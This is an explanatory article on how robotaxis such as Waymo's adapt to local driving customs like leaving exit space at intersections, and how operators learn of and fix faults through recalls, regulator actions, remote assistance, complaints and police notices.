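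People can find a way of driving familiar without approving of it. Many participants called the car that never gave way aggressive or reckless. When the researchers asked those who reacted most strongly, all but two said they expected to meet such driving regularly in New York. One participant found the encounter very stressful but still gave it 10 out of 10 for familiarity. A company that trained its cars to seem familiar could therefore end up copying behavior that local drivers resent.

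Yang and colleagues expect their trained car to do worse in a place with a different driving culture. They haven't shown this yet, and their participants were mostly young New Yorkers who knew a crash couldn't hurt them.

A car trained on several cities at once could learn a gap that is wrong for all of them. Suppose drivers in one city stop one metre behind the vehicle ahead, and drivers in another stop three metres behind. A 4.8-metre car then needs 5.8 metres of exit space in the first city and 7.8 in the second. If it learned the average, it would wait for 6.8 metres in both. It would hold up drivers in the first city who could see that it would fit, and in the second it would enter spaces that local drivers would not.

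The car could learn a separate value for each city, but it would have little data when it first arrived in one. It would also have to work out where one custom ends and the next begins, because maps show the state lines where the law changes but not the places where drivers start leaving three metres instead of one.

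## How robotaxi operators are told and what they change

A human driver who gets honked at for blocking an intersection can do better at the next one. A Waymo taxi generally can't improve until the company's engineers write new software, test it and send it to the whole fleet. Somebody at the company has to find out about the problem first.

### From one school bus to 3,067 cars

The clearest public account of such a correction concerns school buses. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too soon. Waymo described its response in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls.

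| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | New software, dated 20 August, reaches much of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus, then passes it, and Waymo's monitoring picks this up |
| October | Engineers find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix ahead of schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix goes out to all 3,067 cars in stages |
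| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

The recall didn't take any cars off the road, because every car already had the fix. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last car's update. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, before the update had reached every car.

The cause also matters for exit space. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The August software changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The fix made staying stopped for the bus a higher priority than getting out of its way.

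A car waiting for space on the far side of an intersection could make the same mistake. Suppose its software treats a honk from behind as a sign that it is holding someone up. An update that made the car more responsive to other drivers could then send it into a full intersection, even though engineers hadn't changed the rule about intersections. To catch this before release, they would need test scenes in which the car is right to wait and somebody behind it wants it to go.

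Waymo found the first incident through its own monitoring, but NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a single Waymo car that came out of a side street and passed a stopped school bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began looking into whether the fix had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the cars had the update. Waymo had validated the software before releasing it, so passing the company's tests evidently didn't guarantee good behaviour on the street.

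### Keeping cars away from the problem

An operator can also stop sending its cars to places where they drive badly. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, including seven cars on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving the day after the seven incidents and updated the software on the 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June.

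The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three came after Waymo had tightened its limits on 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company demonstrates that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

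A company could treat a troublesome intersection the same way. If drivers kept complaining about robotaxis blocking it, the company could reroute the cars within a day. The complaints would stop, but the cars would be no better at judging whether they had room to clear an intersection, and they might block the next busy one on the new route.

### Asking a person

When a robotaxi's software can't determine how to proceed, it can send a request for help to a worker at a remote centre. These workers give the car guidance on where to go, and many are in the Philippines, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026).

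The arrangement failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections to wait for confirmation from a remote worker, and held up traffic across the city. As an invented example, suppose 200 cars ask for help at once and ten workers each spend 30 seconds on a request. Each worker has 20 cars to handle, so the last car waits ten minutes. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that a bill in the California Senate would limit how many cars one remote worker can watch over.

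When the road beyond an intersection is full, remote help would usually come too late, because a worker who had just opened the camera view would have only a few seconds to judge the queue. If the car wrongly predicted that the queue would move, it might not request help until it was stuck, when the worker could do little but wait for the queue to move.

The requests could still be useful afterwards, because each one records a situation where the software had low confidence. Engineers could collect the requests from cars waiting at green lights and check what happened to the queue next. Mistakes the software made with high confidence wouldn't trigger a request, so engineers would have to find them another way, such as searching the fleet's records for cars that stood still inside an intersection while the cross traffic had a green light.

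### Complaints and parking tickets

Waymo reported 13 complaints per 100,000 trips to the state regulator for California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. It fulfilled 95.5% of about 3.9 million requested trips, which works out to roughly 480 complaints in three months. That number is small, and a driver on the cross street who loses half a minute is unlikely to look up how to complain. A per-trip rate is also better suited to problems inside the taxi than outside it, since one trip can delay 20 other drivers.

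Cities have sometimes relied on emergency calls as evidence. A California State Assembly hearing paper describes a January 2023 letter in which San Francisco's transport authority asked the state to reject Waymo's plan to run commercial taxis throughout the city. The authority cited a series of 911 calls about self-driving cars obstructing traffic and driving erratically. People mostly call 911 about a car that won't move, so a car that was stranded for 40 seconds and then drove off would rarely appear in records of those calls.

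Parking tickets are far more numerous than either. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by mid-July. The fleet also grew, so the rise doesn't show that each car was parking worse. Fines for the 2025 and 2026 tickets came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Obstructing traffic was one of the common offences, but Maxwell gives no figure for it. Some of those tickets could be for blocked intersections, because California lets parking staff ticket them. Most of the rest concern where the cars stopped to pick people up, including 2,038 for using spaces reserved for vehicles such as tour buses.

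### Notices from the police

Until July 2026, California police couldn't ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because the law only let them cite a human driver. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn, they could only report it to the company. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue the manufacturer a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*.

California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how an officer gives a company a notice of noncompliance. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and may first tell the remote operator that it is coming. The officer can also hand it to a company employee at the scene, or send it to the company if there was no traffic stop. The company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was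 a danger to others. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what, if anything, the company has to fix. A spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit if it can't correct the problem or the car keeps breaking the law. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company. He thought the record of violations could matter more, because it lets the DMV act on patterns.

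A notice is more informative than a honk because the officer knows the law, can identify the car and has to write down what it did wrong. But officers can only report the blocked intersections they see. If they see one in 500, a fleet that blocks 1,000 in a month will get about two notices, even if officers write up every case they see. An engineer who read those two notices without knowing how few cases police see would think the problem was rare.

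The DMV doesn't appear to have published a count of the notices, but it has started to require reports of *vehicle immobilizations*, which come closer to a count of blocked traffic. The DMV proposed these reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), among measures to replace the old reports on how often safety drivers took over. Under reporting instructions from the California DMV (2026), companies with driverless cars in service start reporting with the first full calendar quarter after the rules took effect. These reports should reveal cars that stall, but may miss cars that block an intersection, wait for the queue to move and drive off normally.

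### What the cars were doing when they blocked traffic

Robotaxis held up traffic in several widely reported incidents in 2026. Most were stalls, and none of the reports establishes that a car entered an intersection without room to exit.

In early March, Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck while turning right at the same intersection in Culver City, California, and drivers behind them had to change lanes to get past, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. The cause was unknown, though FOX 11 suggested possibilities such as the depth of the kerb, pedestrians or signal timing. Witnesses didn't describe a queue on the road the cars were turning into. FOX 11 told drivers who met a stalled car to contact the police or Waymo's support line.

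San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic jam is harder to classify. Crowds leaving the fireworks caused hours of gridlock, in which some Waymo cars apparently ran out of battery and stopped, some of them in the middle of intersections (BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Angry drivers got out to shout at the stationary cars and found nobody inside. A car might have followed a slow queue into an intersection, got stuck there and then run out of charge, or it might have had a clear exit and lost power halfway across. Both cases look the same in a video taken afterwards, so distinguishing them would require the car's record of how much room it had ahead when it crossed the stop line.

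A 21-second video from Miami Beach, described by Miami New Times, shows two Waymo cars facing each other at an intersection, both waiting to turn, while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one turns right and onlookers cheer. That car had room to leave, so the two were probably giving way to each other. The video's date is unclear. Two cars running the same software may be especially prone to this, since each can be waiting for the other to make a move it would not make itself. Two incidents earlier in the year did not involve an intersection exit full of traffic. In one, a Waymo car stopped on a causeway in Miami and held up at least a dozen vehicles. In the other, a Waymo car trapped a passenger for 45 minutes after it reached the edge of its service area.

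On 6 November, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway had the opposite problem and didn't hold back when it should have. Highway patrol officers were running a *traffic break*, in which they slow all the lanes so that a crew can clear the road ahead, in this case of debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the car tried to get past the patrol cars until an officer steered into its path. It then stayed behind with the other traffic. The car had failed to meet an expectation that most people pick up without being taught. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break but slowing down anyway, because he could see that the police didn't want to be overtaken.

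The highway patrol said it hadn't been in touch with Waymo about the incident. But other people had filmed it, and the video drew more than 3.3 million views. The DMV cited the incident when it announced the freeway ban. Waymo said it "took public feedback seriously" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

These reports are a poor guide to how often robotaxis block intersections. A car that stands still for 20 minutes gives people time to film it and reporters a reason to write about it. Drivers whom a robotaxi delays for 30 seconds at rush hour may honk and then forget about it, particularly where human drivers block intersections every evening.

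### The officer behind the traffic

One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 concerns intersections. On 8 May, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crossing signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The car had enough exit space. Its software had recognised the officer's signal but did not reliably keep obeying it while he was out of sight. Tiền Phong reports that this is the only collision Waymo has linked to the fault.

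Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It filed the recall on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars.

A car with a similar fault could misjudge a full exit. Suppose the car sees that the exit lane is full, and then a bus crosses in front and hides the lane for three seconds. The queue is almost certainly still there, but if the software ignores vehicles once they are hidden, it will treat the exit as empty and the car may go. In both cases, the car should remember what it last saw and act on that until there is evidence of a change. It should follow an officer's signal until the officer gives a new one, but it can gradually lower its estimate that a queue is still there, since the vehicles may have moved while the bus hid them.

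### Misunderstandings on video

Incident reports leave out most of the small misunderstandings between self-driving cars and people because they have no serious consequences. *The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) looks for them in videos of rides in Waymo cars and in Teslas running Full Self-Driving software, posted online by members of the public. It examines short encounters closely, following who slowed down, who moved and how the other side responded.

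They concentrated on yielding, and found that the cars sometimes failed to give way when others expected them to, and sometimes didn't go when somebody gave way to them. In one encounter, a family at the kerb waved a car on, but it stopped beside them, then started moving just as they began to cross. People post videos that they find interesting, so the collection can't show how common these mistakes are.

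Road users take slowing down as a sign that a car is yielding, so a car that slows for another reason can mislead them. When a robotaxi stops at a green light because the road beyond the intersection is full, a pedestrian may think it is letting them cross, and an oncoming driver may think it is letting them turn. If the queue then moves and the robotaxi sets off, anyone who has started to cross or turn is in its path.

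### More assertive cars

In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo was also deliberately making its cars drive more assertively. A Waymo manager said this was necessary for the service to grow in a city as busy as San Francisco.

The change makes sense because a car that gives way to everybody at a four-way stop holds up the drivers behind it, and the standoff in Miami Beach would have been shorter if either car had been bolder. But to a driver behind, a car hesitating on its turn looks much like one waiting for exit space, and an engineer could easily reduce both behaviors at once. If the engineer made the car less hesitant by doubling the penalty for waiting, the threshold for entering in the earlier stop-line example would rise from 40/600, or 0.07, to 80/600, or 0.13. The car would go more promptly at quiet intersections, but it would also accept twice the risk of being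 stranded at busy ones.

The school-bus recall shows that this kind of side effect can happen, although Waymo attributed that fault to a change in prediction rather than a decision to drive more assertively. An engineer could avoid the side effect at full exits by making the car more assertive only when the exit is clear.

### Whether honks count

Waymo's recall reports on school buses and construction zones mention field monitoring, citations and reviews by engineers and safety committees, but neither mentions horns. Each report covers a single fault, so it wouldn't necessarily list every signal that Waymo uses in training. Jacobs notes in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the company has said it uses real-world data to improve its cars. That data could include recordings of horns.

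If an operator did use honks, it would be easiest to use them to pick recordings for review. Suppose the fleet picks up 10,000 honks a day and software keeps only those that came from the side while the car was standing in an intersection. That might leave 100 recordings, few enough for people to watch. Those reviewers would decide what the car had done wrong, so it wouldn't learn anything from the honks of impatient drivers behind it.

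### One change for every car

A company could instead let each car adjust itself to honks. A car that worked mostly in one district would learn local customs, and a bad lesson would affect only that car. But the company would soon be running thousands of different policies. In the school-bus recall, Waymo could identify the affected cars by their software version, and knew that all 3,067 had the fault. If each car had adjusted itself, engineers would have had to test them one at a time, and a regulator couldn't have been sure that a fix for one would work in the rest.

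Because the cars share software, an update can spread a mistake across the fleet as widely as a fix. Suppose each of Waymo's 4,488 cars makes 100 busy crossings a day, and an update raises the share that end with a stranded car from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. (These rates are invented.) The fleet would then block about 450 more intersections a day. At 600 vehicle-seconds each, other drivers would lose a total of 75 hours a day. If finding and fixing the fault took eight weeks, as it did with the school buses, the fleet would block about 25,000 extra intersections. A human commuter who developed the same habit and made five busy crossings a day would block one more intersection every 200 days.

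Releasing an update in stages limits the damage and gives the company a fair comparison. While half the cars in a city have the new software and half still have the old, both halves meet the same traffic, weather and impatient drivers. If each half has 500 cars and each car makes 100 busy crossings a day, each half makes 50,000 crossings a day. If the old software strands 50 cars that day and the new software strands 100, the difference is too large to be luck, and the company can stop the release that evening. The company will notice the difference only if it counts stranded cars as well as collisions, complaints and tickets.
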